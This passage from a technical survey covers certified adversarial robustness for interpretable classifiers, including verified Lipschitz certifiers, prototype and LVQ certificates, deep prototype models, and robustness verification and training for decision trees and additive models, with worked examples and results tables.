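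Programming errors can also invalidate a certifier's guarantees, even when the underlying theorem is correct. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three flaws in the published GloRo certifier. A safeguard against division by zero made it underestimate the Lipschitz constants of networks with small weights. It also mishandled ties, so it certified at any radius predictions that gave all classes equal scores, although such inputs lie on the decision boundary. Rounding could turn a tiny Lipschitz constant into zero, and the certifier then certified every prediction as robust.

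Tobler and colleagues demonstrated the first flaw by rescaling the weights of an ordinary MNIST network while leaving its behaviour essentially unchanged. The certifier then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. But they found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 certified images out of the 10,000 in the test set.

They then wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about the code. It uses Gram iteration and exact fractions, and it rounds every square root upwards. On an MNIST network trained with GloRo's method, it certified 95.74% of the test predictions at a radius of 0.3, while the unverified program certified 95.76%. Attacks showed that at most 97.46% could be robust. Certifying each prediction took about 8 milliseconds. Computing the Lipschitz bounds beforehand took 17 minutes for this network and 19 hours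 for a CIFAR-10 network.

The verified program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, and its proof relies on a few standard facts of linear algebra that Dafny didn't check. The proof also assumes that the network itself computes with exact numbers, but real networks round at every step.

Rounding matters more as designers use shorter number formats to train larger models. LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose rounding can change a number by up to about 0.4%. If rounding raised the spectral norm of each of 32 layers by that much, the network's constant would be 1.14, and radii computed with a constant of 1 would be 14% too large. A developer could correct for this by computing an upper bound on the spectral norm of each stored matrix after training, as Tobler and colleagues do, and dividing the radii by the product of those bounds. Rounding while the network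 processes an input would still need its own bound.

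## Prototype classifiers, shallow and deep

A nearest-prototype classifier stores labelled examples, called prototypes, and gives each input the label of the closest one. Moving an input can't change its distance to a prototype by more than the distance moved, so the model has a known limit on its rate of change without any special layers. A certificate therefore needs only the distances to the closest prototype and to the closest one with a different label, which the model computes anyway. When the model measures distance in ℓ2, a longer calculation gives the exact robust radius.

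Distances between raw pixels work badly for photographs, so many designs compare inputs only after a deep network has transformed them. The certificate then covers changes to the network's output, and extending it to changes in the image requires the network's Lipschitz constant.

### Half the difference between two distances

Most certified prototype classifiers use learning vector quantization (LVQ), in which training moves the prototypes to positions that classify well. On MNIST, each prototype is an image, so a person can compare the input with the prototype that determined its label.

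Let d⁺ be the distance from an input to the nearest prototype with the right label, and d⁻ the distance to the nearest one with a wrong label. The model is correct when d⁺ is smaller than d⁻. By the triangle inequality, an input change of length ε can increase d⁺ by at most ε and reduce d⁻ by at most ε. The label therefore stays the same as long as 2ε is less than d⁻ − d⁺, which gives the certified radius

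r = (d⁻ − d⁺) / 2

For example, suppose the input is (1, 1), the correct prototype is (0, 0) and the wrong one is (4, 0). In ℓ2, d⁺ is √2 ≈ 1.41 and d⁻ is √10 ≈ 3.16, so the certified radius is 0.87.

In *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms*, Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann proved this result for every seminorm, a measure of length that may count some nonzero changes as zero. Their proof allows infinitely many prototypes, such as all the points of a plane that approximates the variation within a class. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, Voráček and Hein (2022) later showed that the proof needs little more than the triangle inequality, so the certificate also works for distances that don't come from a seminorm.

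The certificate can also serve as a training goal. The loss max(0, d⁺ − d⁻ + 2ε) is zero exactly when the certified radius is at least the target ε. For ε = 1, the example has a loss of 0.25. Because such losses can make training unstable, a common method, generalized LVQ (GLVQ), instead minimises (d⁺ − d⁻) / (d⁺ + d⁻).

### The distance to the bisecting plane

In ℓ2, the points equally far from two prototypes form a plane halfway between them, and the label changes there. In the example, this is the line x₁ = 2, which is exactly 1.0 from the input. The half-difference certificate of 0.87 is therefore sound but 13% smaller than the true distance.

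With two prototypes, the classifier is a linear classifier in disguise. The model compares two squared distances, and the squared length of the input cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The formula for linear classifiers then gives the exact radius:

r = (d⁻² − d⁺²) / (2‖w⁻ − w⁺‖)

Here w⁺ and w⁻ are the two prototypes. In the example, this is (10 − 2) / (2 × 4) = 1.

Since d⁻² − d⁺² equals (d⁻ − d⁺)(d⁻ + d⁺), the exact radius is the half-difference multiplied by (d⁻ + d⁺) / ‖w⁻ − w⁺‖. This factor equals 1 only when the input lies on the line segment between the prototypes, and it grows as the input moves away from both. If the input in the example moves from (1, 1) to (1, 10), its distance from the plane stays 1.0, but the half-difference falls to 0.20.

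An image has many coordinates like the second one here, which add to both distances without helping to separate the classes. For an MNIST model with 4,000 prototypes, Voráček and Hein found an average certified radius of 0.39 with the half-difference and 1.86 with bisecting planes, compared with an exact average of 1.99.

A loose certificate can make a model look far less robust than it is. With the half-difference certificate, the GLVQ model from the seminorm paper had a certified accuracy of 34.4% on MNIST at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Voráček and Hein computed exact radii for the model and found that its true robust accuracy was 67.1%.

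### Several prototypes and other norms

When a class has several prototypes, an input's label changes only if the input moves closer to some wrong prototype than to every right one. To do so, it must cross every plane that separates that wrong prototype from a right one. The distance to the farthest of these planes is a lower bound on how far the input must move, and the smallest such bound over all wrong prototypes is a certified radius.

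Suppose the input is (0, 0), the right prototypes are (0, 2) and (0, −2), and the wrong one is (4, 0). The half-difference gives a radius of 1. The plane certificate gives 1.34, the distance to each of the two planes. But the nearest point on one plane, (1.2, −0.6), is still closer to the other right prototype than to the wrong one. The nearest point on or beyond both planes is (1.5, 0), which is 2.5 from all three prototypes, so the exact radius is 1.5.

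Finding such a point requires solving a quadratic program, which minimises a squared length under linear constraints. A solver might need one program for each wrong prototype, or 3,600 for the model with 4,000 prototypes. The plane bounds show that most wrong prototypes are too far away to matter, so Voráček and Hein solved fewer than two programs per image on average, in about half a second. Their calculation also requires pixel values to stay between 0 and 1, which excludes some harmful points and enlarges the radius.

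The plane formula also works when the classifier measures distance in ℓ2 but the threat model uses another norm. Only the denominator changes, to twice the dual norm of w⁻ − w⁺. For an input at (1, 1) and prototypes at (0, 0) and (3, 4), the squared distances are 2 and 13, so the radius is 11/10 = 1.10 in ℓ2, 11/14 = 0.79 in ℓ∞ and 11/8 = 1.38 in ℓ1.

One model can therefore have exact guarantees in several norms. The ℓ2 classifier that Voráček and Hein trained on MNIST was correct and robust on 85.8% of test images against all ℓ1 changes up to 1, ℓ2 changes up to 0.3 and ℓ∞ changes up to 0.1. A neural network trained specifically for robustness in several norms had a certified figure of 79.2%, and attacks showed that its true figure was at most 87.6%.

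Classifiers that use other distances are harder to certify. If the classifier uses ℓ1 distance, finding the exact radius for ℓ1 or ℓ2 changes is NP-hard even with two prototypes. If it uses ℓ∞ distance, the problem is easy with two prototypes, but solving it exactly with many is NP-hard.

### How shallow prototype models compare with networks

Voráček and Hein trained their prototypes to maximise the average plane certificate, with each certificate capped at a chosen radius so that a few very safe inputs couldn't dominate the average. The table compares the resulting classifier with others on MNIST at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. GloRo and the network with orthogonal convolutions both rely on known Lipschitz constants.

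| Model | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Empirical robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes trained on plane certificates | 97.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| GLVQ | 95.8% | 67.1% | 67.1% |
| Every training image as a prototype | 96.9% | 47.3% | 47.3% |
| GloRo | 97.0% | 62.8% | 81.9% |
| Orthogonal convolutions | 98.1% | 61.0% | 75.5% |

The last two columns are equal for the prototype models because their radii are exact. The prototypes trained on plane certificates have the highest certified accuracy, 73.0%, but GloRo may be more robust, since its true robust accuracy lies between 62.8% and 81.9%.

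Randomized smoothing had a higher certified accuracy at a radius of 1.5, 81.8% compared with 75.5% for the prototypes. The same smoothed model couldn't certify any input at a radius of 2, where the prototypes still had a certified accuracy of 56.1%.

Neural networks are clearly ahead in other settings. On MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, a prototype classifier using ℓ∞ distance had a certified accuracy of 78.7%, compared with 93.1% for an ℓ∞-distance network. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, the ℓ2 prototypes had 41.9% certified accuracy and 49.2% clean accuracy, compared with 58.4% and 77.0% for GloRo. Voráček and Hein expected this result, since ℓ2 distance between pixels is a poor measure of whether two photographs show similar things.

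### Classification by components

An LVQ prototype belongs to one class and provides evidence only through its closeness to the input. *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (Saralajew, Rana and colleagues, 2024) develops a version of classification by components, in which classes share stored examples, called components, and can also use a component's absence as evidence. The digit 7, for instance, might require a horizontal bar at the top and no closed loop.

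The model gives each component k a detection value dₖ = exp(−distance/σₖ), which is 1 when the input equals the component and falls towards 0 with distance. For each class, rₖ is the probability that the component should be present, and the weights bₖ, which add up to 1, show how much each component matters. The class score is

p(x) = Σ bₖ [rₖdₖ + (1 − rₖ)(1 − dₖ)]

For example, suppose a class gives equal weight to two components and requires the first to be present and the second to be absent. If their detection values are 0.9 and 0.2, the class's score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.85.

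The certificate again uses the triangle inequality, which implies that an input change of length ε alters each distance by at most ε. The change therefore multiplies or divides each detection value by at most t = exp(ε/σ), where σ is the smallest of the σₖ. In the worst case, every value that supports the right class shrinks by this factor and every value that supports the rival grows by it. Setting the two class scores equal in this case gives a quadratic equation in t, whose positive solution gives the radius σ·ln t. If each class has one component of its own and uses no negative evidence, and all the σₖ are equal, this formula reduces to the half-difference certificate.

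With more components, the bound becomes conservative, because an input usually can't move in the worst direction for all of them at once. The experiments also used squared distances, for which the bound has a different form. The table gives MNIST results at an ℓ2 radius of 1 for small models with 20 components, or two prototypes per class for GLVQ.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Empirical robust accuracy |
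|---|---|---|---|
| GLVQ | 80.5% | 32.3% | 59.6% |
| Components, ordinary training | 87.4% | 0.2% | 68.1% |
| Components, trained to increase the bound | 87.8% | 15.2% | 62.8% |
| Components extended to planes, ordinary training | 95.9% | 0.0% | 84.5% |

The last model resisted attack on 84.5% of images, yet the bound certified almost none of them. Training on the bound increased certified accuracy but reduced accuracy under attack from 68.1% to 62.8%. Saralajew and colleagues attribute the low certified accuracy to repeated use of the triangle inequality, and say it is unclear why all these shallow models resist attacks so well. GLVQ's certified accuracy of 32.3% also comes from the half-difference, so it too may be far below the model's true robust accuracy.

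### Certificates in a perceptual metric

To classify photographs, Voráček and Hein replaced pixel distance with LPIPS, which agrees better with people's judgements of image similarity. LPIPS passes both images through a fixed neural network, scales the features at each position to a standard length and measures the ℓ2 distance between the results. A prototype classifier that uses LPIPS is therefore an ordinary ℓ2 prototype classifier in the network's feature space, and the plane certificates apply in that space.

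The standard length also allows larger certificates. Each feature vector lies on a sphere and has no negative entries, so many points in feature space can't come from any image. Suppose the features have two coordinates and length 1, and the prototypes are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The line halfway between the prototypes is 0.71 from an input at (1, 0), but the nearest point on both that line and the unit circle is 0.77 away. In the real feature space, which has far more coordinates, these constraints increased the certified radii considerably.

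On CIFAR-10, the perceptual classifier had a clean accuracy of 80.3%. At the LPIPS radius used for comparison, its certified accuracy was 40.5% and its accuracy under attack was 70.3%. An adversarially trained network by Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi had a clean accuracy of 71.6% and an accuracy under attack of 9.8% in the same threat model.

These guarantees don't extend to small pixel changes. When each colour value could change by 2/255, the perceptual classifier's accuracy under attack was 23%, and at 8/255 it was 0%. A tiny pixel change can be large in LPIPS because the network that computes the features can magnify it.

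### The composition theorem

The same problem affects every prototype classifier that works on the output of a deep embedding network φ. The half-difference certificate shows how far φ(x) can move before the label changes, but it gives no guarantee for x itself, because an unconstrained φ could turn an arbitrarily small change in x into a large change in φ(x).

Khalid and Paaßen, in *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training*, state the missing condition as a theorem. If the classifier is robust at φ(x) with radius ε, and φ magnifies distances from x by a factor of at most L, then the whole model is robust at x with radius ε/L. This holds because an input change of length at most ε/L moves φ(x) by at most L × ε/L = ε, and the label stays the same within that distance.

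For example, an embedding radius of 0.87 with L = 10 gives an input radius of 0.087. As with a network's scores, rescaling the embedding doesn't increase the input radius, because ε and L change by the same factor.

Khalid and Paaßen call their theorem "somewhat trivial", and the self-explaining network's conditional certificate used the same step to limit how far concepts can move. The theorem's practical value depends on knowing L. An embedding built from 1-Lipschitz layers would guarantee L = 1, and the half-difference would then be a certified radius for the image. Khalid and Paaßen instead used the penalty on random neighbours described earlier, which doesn't guarantee any value of L.

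### The Bielefeld experiments

In the first study, presented in April 2026, Khalid and Paaßen compared a linear layer with a GLVQ classifier, each on two embeddings, one trained with the penalty and one trained without it. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten easily distinguished classes. The only attack was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel's value once in the direction that increases the loss. GLVQ with the penalty was the most robust combination on all three datasets.

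Khan and colleagues extended the comparison to six models and stronger attacks. They trained each embedding with a linear layer, froze it, and then fitted a linear support vector machine (SVM) and a GLVQ classifier with one prototype per class. The three classifiers therefore used the same features, which separated the effect of the classifier from that of the embedding. The target for L was 0.032.

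The clearest gains were on MNIST. With the penalty, GLVQ had an accuracy of 98.1% on clean images and 52.9% under projected gradient descent (PGD) when each pixel could change by up to 0.20. Without it, every model's accuracy under this attack fell to nearly zero. The average ℓ2 change that the Carlini–Wagner attack needed to succeed rose from 1.57 to 2.93 for GLVQ and from 0.91 to 1.79 for the other two classifiers.

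Results on colour photographs were weaker. For GLVQ on CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack needed an average change of 0.194 both with and without the penalty. On Imagenette, the penalty reduced GLVQ's clean accuracy from 76.4% to 67.2%, and the SVM with the penalty was generally more robust than GLVQ under PGD. The theorem doesn't explain why GLVQ gained more from the penalty than the SVM on some datasets and less on others. This may be partly because the attacks maximised a different loss for GLVQ than for the other two classifiers, and some losses may guide an attack better than others.

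Khan and colleagues checked how well training had enforced L by comparing training images with random neighbours. They counted how often the embedding stretched the distance by more than 0.032 and measured the average stretch.

| Dataset | Penalty weight | Pairs over the limit | Average stretch | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 86.7% | 0.049 | 98.47% |
| MNIST | 10 | 25.2% | 0.028 | 98.32% |
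| MNIST | 100 | 4.1% | 0.021 | 98.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 100.0% | 0.200 | 78.12% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95.2% | 0.081 | 75.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 40.1% | 0.034 | 67.00% |
| Imagenette | 1 | 98.3% | 0.103 | 76.36% |
| Imagenette | 10 | 55.1% | 0.041 | 66.49% |
| Imagenette | 100 | 13.1% | 0.023 | 30.69% |

With the weight of 10 used in the main experiments, the average stretch on CIFAR-10 was 2.5 times the target, so dividing by 0.032 would overstate the radius of a typical image by at least that factor. The factor could be much larger, since random neighbours rarely lie in the steepest direction. A weight of 100 brought the average close to the target but still left 40% of pairs over the limit. For these reasons, Khan and colleagues say that ε/L is not a certified radius.

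Even a correct value of L wouldn't have proved the 52.9% result. The theorem uses ℓ2 distance, and a change of 0.20 in all 784 pixels has an ℓ2 length of 5.6. The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded with changes averaging only 2.93 in ℓ2 length, so no sound ℓ2 certificate could reach 5.6 for a typical image. Voráček and Hein's shallow ℓ∞ prototype classifier already has a stronger ℓ∞ guarantee, with a certified accuracy of 78.7% on MNIST at the larger radius of 0.3, although its clean accuracy is lower, at 94.7%.

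The follow-up also raises doubts about the first study, which set L = 1. Khan and colleagues found that targets above about 0.7 had almost no effect, because ordinary training already kept sampled stretches below them. They also report that in preliminary experiments with L = 1 they mistakenly included the penalty in the loss that the attack maximised, which made the models look much more robust than they were. They don't say whether this error affected the published April results.

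### Are deep prototype models interpretable?

A shallow prototype classifier's explanation is easy to check, because a person can see the input image and the prototype and recompute the distance between them. Deep versions often present their predictions in the same way, as resemblance to a stored example. Saralajew and colleagues argue that calling these deep models interpretable is misleading, and that they are at best "partially interpretable". They cite several other groups that have also questioned the models' interpretability.

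One objection to deep prototype models concerns their final layer. Many of them multiply each similarity by a learned weight, so the most similar prototype may not determine the label. In PIPNet, a model that recognises bird species from parts of the image, the average weight is 14.1 for the blue jay and 8.7 for the green jay. In one case, PIPNet labelled a fish crow as a common raven. The most similar prototype, a patch of feathers, correctly indicated a crow, but a less similar one, a hooked beak, had a higher weight.

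A better final layer can fix this. When Saralajew and colleagues replaced PIPNet's final layer with classification by components, whose weights are probabilities, accuracy on a standard set of bird photographs rose from 84.3% to 87.8%. Without evidence from absent components, accuracy was only 28.6%. The designers of ProtoPNet, an influential earlier model, had considered such negative reasoning unintuitive for people. The new layer is therefore more consistent but not necessarily easier to follow.

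The other part of the objection is harder to answer. A deep network computes the similarity, so a person can't see why two images count as close. In the attack on PrototypeDL, for example, small pixel changes made a 0 the nearest prototype to an image that still looked like a 2.

Khan and colleagues store each prototype as an image and pass it through the same embedding as the input. A person can therefore always view the prototype, whereas one that training places freely in feature space may not correspond to any image. However, training adjusts the stored image's pixels only to improve classification, so the image may stop looking like a member of its class.

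A true Lipschitz bound would also help, because it would prevent small pixel changes from greatly changing an image's embedding. But two images that look completely different could still have the same embedding, so a model could have a valid certificate and still explain its prediction with a prototype that doesn't resemble the input.

The Bielefeld researchers also argue that robustness is evidence of interpretability, since a model that sees images as people do should change its answer only when a person would. Their MNIST results partly support this, because GLVQ with the penalty failed mainly on digits that had become hard to recognise, but on the colour photographs the models failed when a person would still have given the original label. Khalid and Paaßen call for user studies to measure how much interpretability remains after a deep embedding. Saralajew and colleagues claim only partial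 interpretability for their deep model. They add that users may read their own expectations into its components and that the field still lacks quantitative ways to test such interpretations.

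## Decision trees and additive models

Decision trees and additive models usually work directly on measured features, such as a person's income or the brightness of a pixel, so their certificates don't depend on a deep embedding. A tree's output jumps wherever a feature crosses a threshold, so its certificates use the positions of the thresholds rather than a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant, which would not be finite. Exact certificates take little computation for a single tree, and also for a sum of one-feature curves if every feature can change independently. Verification becomes hard when the features' combined change is limited or when many deep trees contribute to one score.

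### A readable rule can be brittle

Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant earns more than $50,000 a year. The rule is easy to understand, but an applicant who earns $50,001 loses the loan if that figure falls by one dollar. For an applicant who earns $80,000, the figure would have to fall by $30,000.

Training can place thresholds very close to common input values. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, examined a tree ensemble that distinguishes handwritten 2s from 6s. More than 80% of MNIST pixels are either 0 or 1, and the ensemble had many thresholds near those values. If a threshold is at 0.01, a black pixel crosses it after a change too small to see. The ensemble classified 99.6% of unaltered digits correctly, but its true robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 was 10.4%.

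*Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (2019) reports that a classifier's confidence was a poor indication of its robustness, and that models with shallower trees tended to be more robust even when their accuracy was similar.

### The exact radius of a single tree

Each leaf of a decision tree receives the inputs that pass a particular series of threshold tests. These inputs form a box, with an interval for each feature, and the boxes fill the input space without overlapping. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) measures the distance from a given input to every box with a different label. The smallest of these distances is the robust radius.

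To move an input into a box, we must move each feature outside its interval to the nearest end of that interval, and we can leave the other features unchanged. The ℓ∞ distance from the input to the box is the largest of these moves.

Suppose a tree first tests whether x₁ ≤ 0.5. If so, it outputs "no" when x₂ ≤ 0.6 and "yes" otherwise. If not, it outputs "no" when x₂ ≤ 0.45 and "yes" otherwise. For the input (0.4, 0.3), the tree outputs "no".

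| Leaf | Label | Move in x₁ | Move in x₂ | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≤ 0.5, x₂ ≤ 0.6 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ ≤ 0.5, x₂ > 0.6 | yes | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| x₁ > 0.5, x₂ ≤ 0.45 | no | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| x₁ > 0.5, x₂ > 0.45 | yes | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The radius is 0.15, the distance to the nearest "yes" leaf. A change of slightly more than 0.10 can move the input to another "no" leaf, which keeps the label the same but changes the path that a person would read as the explanation.

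The calculation is exact because every input with a different label lies in one of the boxes, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the tree. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows that it works for every ℓp norm, since only the way of combining the moves changes. In the example, the nearest "yes" leaf is √(0.10² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.18 away in ℓ2.

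### Additive models, one feature at a time

An additive model computes a score f(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), with a separate curve for each feature. A sum of decision stumps, which are trees with a single threshold, is an additive model because the stumps that test the same feature add up to one step-shaped curve. An explainable boosting machine is also additive. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) describes it as a sum of one-feature functions fitted with boosted trees. Boosting adds small models one at a time, choosing each to improve the current sum.

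Because an ℓ∞ limit applies to each feature separately, Andriushchenko and Hein can split the search for the lowest score into one search per feature:

min f(x + δ) = b + Σₖ min fₖ(xₖ + δₖ), where each |δₖ| ≤ ε

Suppose the score is 1.0 and a positive score gives the label "yes". Within ±0.1 of the input, the first curve can fall by at most 0.3 and the second by at most 0.5. The score therefore can't fall below 1.0 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.2, which certifies the label. This bound is exact because both drops can happen at once.

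The search has to check every step of a curve within the allowed range. If x₁ = 0.5 and the first curve is at its lowest only between 0.56 and 0.58, checking only the endpoints 0.4 and 0.6 would miss the drop. If the thresholds are sorted first, the time to search T stumps grows as T log T per input.

Neural additive models replace each step-shaped curve with the output of a small single-input neural network. Finding the exact minimum of this output is usually infeasible, so *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses a general network verifier to bound it. The verifier checks whether the curve stays above a chosen value, and each check halves the interval that contains the minimum.

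Bassan and colleagues use these bounds to find the smallest set of features that guarantees the label when those features are fixed and the others vary within ε. If the set is empty, the label is robust in the ordinary sense. Otherwise, fixing the features that can lower the score most gives the smallest set. For example, if the score is 1.0 and two features can lower it by 0.7 and 0.5, the label isn't certified because the total drop of 1.2 exceeds the score. Fixing the first feature leaves a drop of 0.5, which is too small to change the label. On FICO HELOC, a dataset of home-equity credit applications, the sets averaged 5.6 features. A standard method that tries to release features in a fixed order produced sets averaging 15.6.

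They also tested replacing the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced points on each curve. The verifier could confirm only 31% of the feature sets found this way on a credit dataset and 25% on FICO HELOC. People usually interpret these models by plotting the curves, but a plot made from samples can miss a dip that would change the label.

### Budgets that features share

The search no longer separates by feature under ℓ2, because moving one feature leaves less of the budget for the others. Suppose again that the score is 1.0, and that each of two features lowers it by 0.6 after moving by 0.08. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, either feature can move that far alone. Adding the two drops gives a lower bound of −0.2 on the score, so the label isn't certified. But moving both features that far takes √(0.08² + 0.08²) ≈ 0.113, which exceeds the budget. The score can't fall below 0.4, so the label is safe.

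Adding the separate drops is still sound, because it only overestimates what an attacker can do. An exact verifier has to work out which thresholds are worth crossing. This is the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. Wang and colleagues use this to prove that exact verification is NP-complete for sums of stumps under ℓ1, ℓ2 and every other ℓp norm with p between zero and infinity. They also give a faster approximate method, which divides the budget into small units and rounds in the attacker's favour to keep the result sound.

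The calculation is easier when the limit is on the number of features that change. If at most K features may change, by any amount, the worst total drop is found by sorting the features by their worst individual drops and adding up the K largest.

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, avoid the knapsack problem by certifying a different classifier, based on randomized smoothing. Its certified radius depends on how often noisy copies of the input get the winning label. For stumps, a program can compute this frequency without sampling. If the noise is independent across features, so are the outputs of the curves, and the program can round the stump values to a grid and then combine the output distributions one feature at a time. The resulting ℓ1 and ℓ2 certificates hold with certainty, but only for the smoothed classifier, not the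 original one. Processing about 2,000 digits with more than 500 stumps took about 1.2 seconds.

### Interactions between features

Even under ℓ∞, the search can't be done one term at a time if a feature appears in several terms. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two terms that both depend on x₂, which can be 0 or 1. At x₂ = 0 the terms are −2 and 3, and at x₂ = 1 they are 3 and −2. The score is 1 in both cases, but adding the lowest value of each term gives −4, which would require x₂ to be 0 and 1 at the same time.

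Merging terms that share features into one block solves this problem, because the blocks then have no features in common and their worst cases add up exactly again. However, each block requires a search over several features at once. On a bike-rental dataset, Refaeli and colleagues raised test accuracy from 91.6% to 93.0% by allowing interactions among four features instead of two. The largest blocks grew from four features to six, and the researchers' method for finding the smallest sufficient set of features had much more difficulty than with two-feature and three-feature interactions, where it had solved every case.

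### Why ensembles of deeper trees are hard to verify

Random forests and gradient-boosted trees add the outputs of many trees, each of which may test several features. A simple lower bound adds up the smallest leaf value that each tree can reach within the allowed changes. This bound is sound, but it may be loose because the leaves may require incompatible inputs.

For example, suppose tree A outputs −0.4 when x₁ > 0.55 and 0.6 otherwise, tree B outputs −0.3 when x₁ ≤ 0.45 and 0.5 otherwise, and tree C outputs at least 0.2. Adding the lowest values gives −0.5, which doesn't certify a positive label. But no input can reach the lowest leaf of both A and B. Together, those two trees output at least −0.4 + 0.5 = 0.1, so the total is at least 0.3 and the positive label is certified.

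In this example, grouping the tests by feature would be enough, as it is for stumps. Deeper trees combine tests on several features, so a verifier may have to consider combinations of leaves, of which 100 trees with 16 leaves each have about 10¹²⁰. Chen and colleagues credit Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, with showing that the exact problem is NP-complete. Kantchelian and his co-authors solved it with mixed-integer programming, which Tjeng and colleagues later also used for neural networks.

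Chen and colleagues turn the problem into a graph search. Each leaf within reach of the input is a node, and a line connects two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. If every pair of boxes in a group overlaps, all of them share at least one point. A set of leaves, one from each tree, is therefore reachable exactly when every two of them are connected, which makes the set a clique. The exact worst case is the lowest total value among these cliques.

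The method merges a few trees at a time to avoid listing every clique. It finds all compatible combinations of leaves within each group, treats each combination as a leaf of a larger tree, and adds the lowest value from each group to get a bound. In the example, merging A and B raises the bound from −0.5 to 0.3. Further merging tightens the bound until it is exact, and stopping early still gives a sound certificate.

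The table compares average ℓ∞ radii and times per input for boosted trees, with all features scaled between 0 and 1. The attack needs only the model's predicted labels. "Robust" refers to an earlier training method that chooses splits by their performance under worst-case changes.

| Dataset and training | Change found by attack | Exact radius | Certified radius | Time, exact | Time, certificate |
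|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, ordinary | 0.221 | 0.210 | 0.208 | 0.012 s | 0.001 s |
| Breast cancer, robust | 0.404 | 0.400 | 0.399 | 0.009 s | 0.001 s |
| Digits 2 and 6, ordinary | 0.152 | 0.057 | 0.046 | 23.0 s | 0.59 s |
| Digits 2 and 6, robust | 0.397 | 0.313 | 0.308 | 91.5 s | 3.7 s |
| Web spam, ordinary | 0.027 | 0.00076 | 0.0005 | 47.2 s | 0.40 s |
| Web spam, robust | 0.048 | 0.015 | 0.011 | 83.7 s | 0.35 s |

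The certificates recover between 66% and nearly 100% of the exact radius. The attack is much less reliable. On the ordinary web-spam model, it found changes that were on average 36 times larger than necessary.

Another approach is to restrict the ensemble so that a change to one feature can affect at most one tree. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) introduces large-spread ensembles, which do this by keeping thresholds on the same feature in different trees more than twice the allowed change apart. For changes of up to 0.1, for example, the thresholds are more than 0.2 apart. Verification then takes polynomial time, and the paper reports a limited loss of accuracy. The idea originally applied only to trees that vote for a class, and *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) builds on it.

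### Training stumps and trees for certified robustness

Andriushchenko and Hein also use their certificates during training. Ordinary boosting picks each new stump to reduce the loss on the training inputs, whereas their method picks it to reduce the loss under the worst allowed change to each input. The loss for a positive example is exp(−score), so a score of 1.0 gives a loss of 0.37. If an allowed change can lower that score to 0.2, robust training uses a loss of 0.82.

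The difference affects where the thresholds go. Suppose a feature is 0.2 for one class and 0.8 for the other. Any threshold between those values separates the training examples, but only one between 0.45 and 0.55 still separates them after every change of up to 0.25. For a fixed threshold, finding the best pair of output values is a convex problem, so any local minimum is also a global one.

For stumps, training computes the worst-case loss exactly. For deeper trees, it uses a bound on that loss, found by summing the lowest reachable leaf value in each tree, and it prunes each new tree so that adding it lowers the bound on the training data. The table gives clean accuracy and then true robust accuracy, converted from error rates. The trees have depth four.

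| Dataset | ε (ℓ∞) | Ordinary trees | Robust stumps | Robust trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 99.3% / 19.0% | 94.9% / 89.1% | 99.3% / 93.4% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 77.3% / 44.8% | 72.7% / 68.2% | 72.7% / 64.3% |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.3 | 99.6% / 10.4% | 97.0% / 90.8% | 99.3% / 96.2% |
| Sandals and sneakers | 0.1 | 98.3% / 0.2% | 94.3% / 89.2% | 96.4% / 92.0% |
| 30 and 70 speed-limit signs | 8/255 | 85.8% / 68.6% | 87.1% / 72.4% | 86.2% / 79.1% |

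Robust training also makes the simple bound almost exact. Across the study's eight datasets, the bound certified an accuracy within 0.5 percentage points of the true robust accuracy for robust trees. For ordinary trees, the gap reached 10.4 points.

The robust digit model resists input changes because almost all of its thresholds lie between 0.3 and 0.7. A black pixel can rise only to 0.3 and a white one can fall only to 0.7, so most pixels can't cross these thresholds.

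On all ten MNIST digits at ε = 0.3, the robust trees had a clean accuracy of 97.3% and a certified accuracy of 87.5%. The best convolutional network in the comparison had a certified accuracy of 92.0%. On Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.1, the trees had a certified accuracy of 76.8%, compared with 69.3% for the networks that Croce and colleagues trained with the maximum-margin regularizer. These models are hard to read because each consists of many trees up to 30 levels deep, whereas a sum of stumps can be displayed as one curve per feature.

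### Recent work and rule lists

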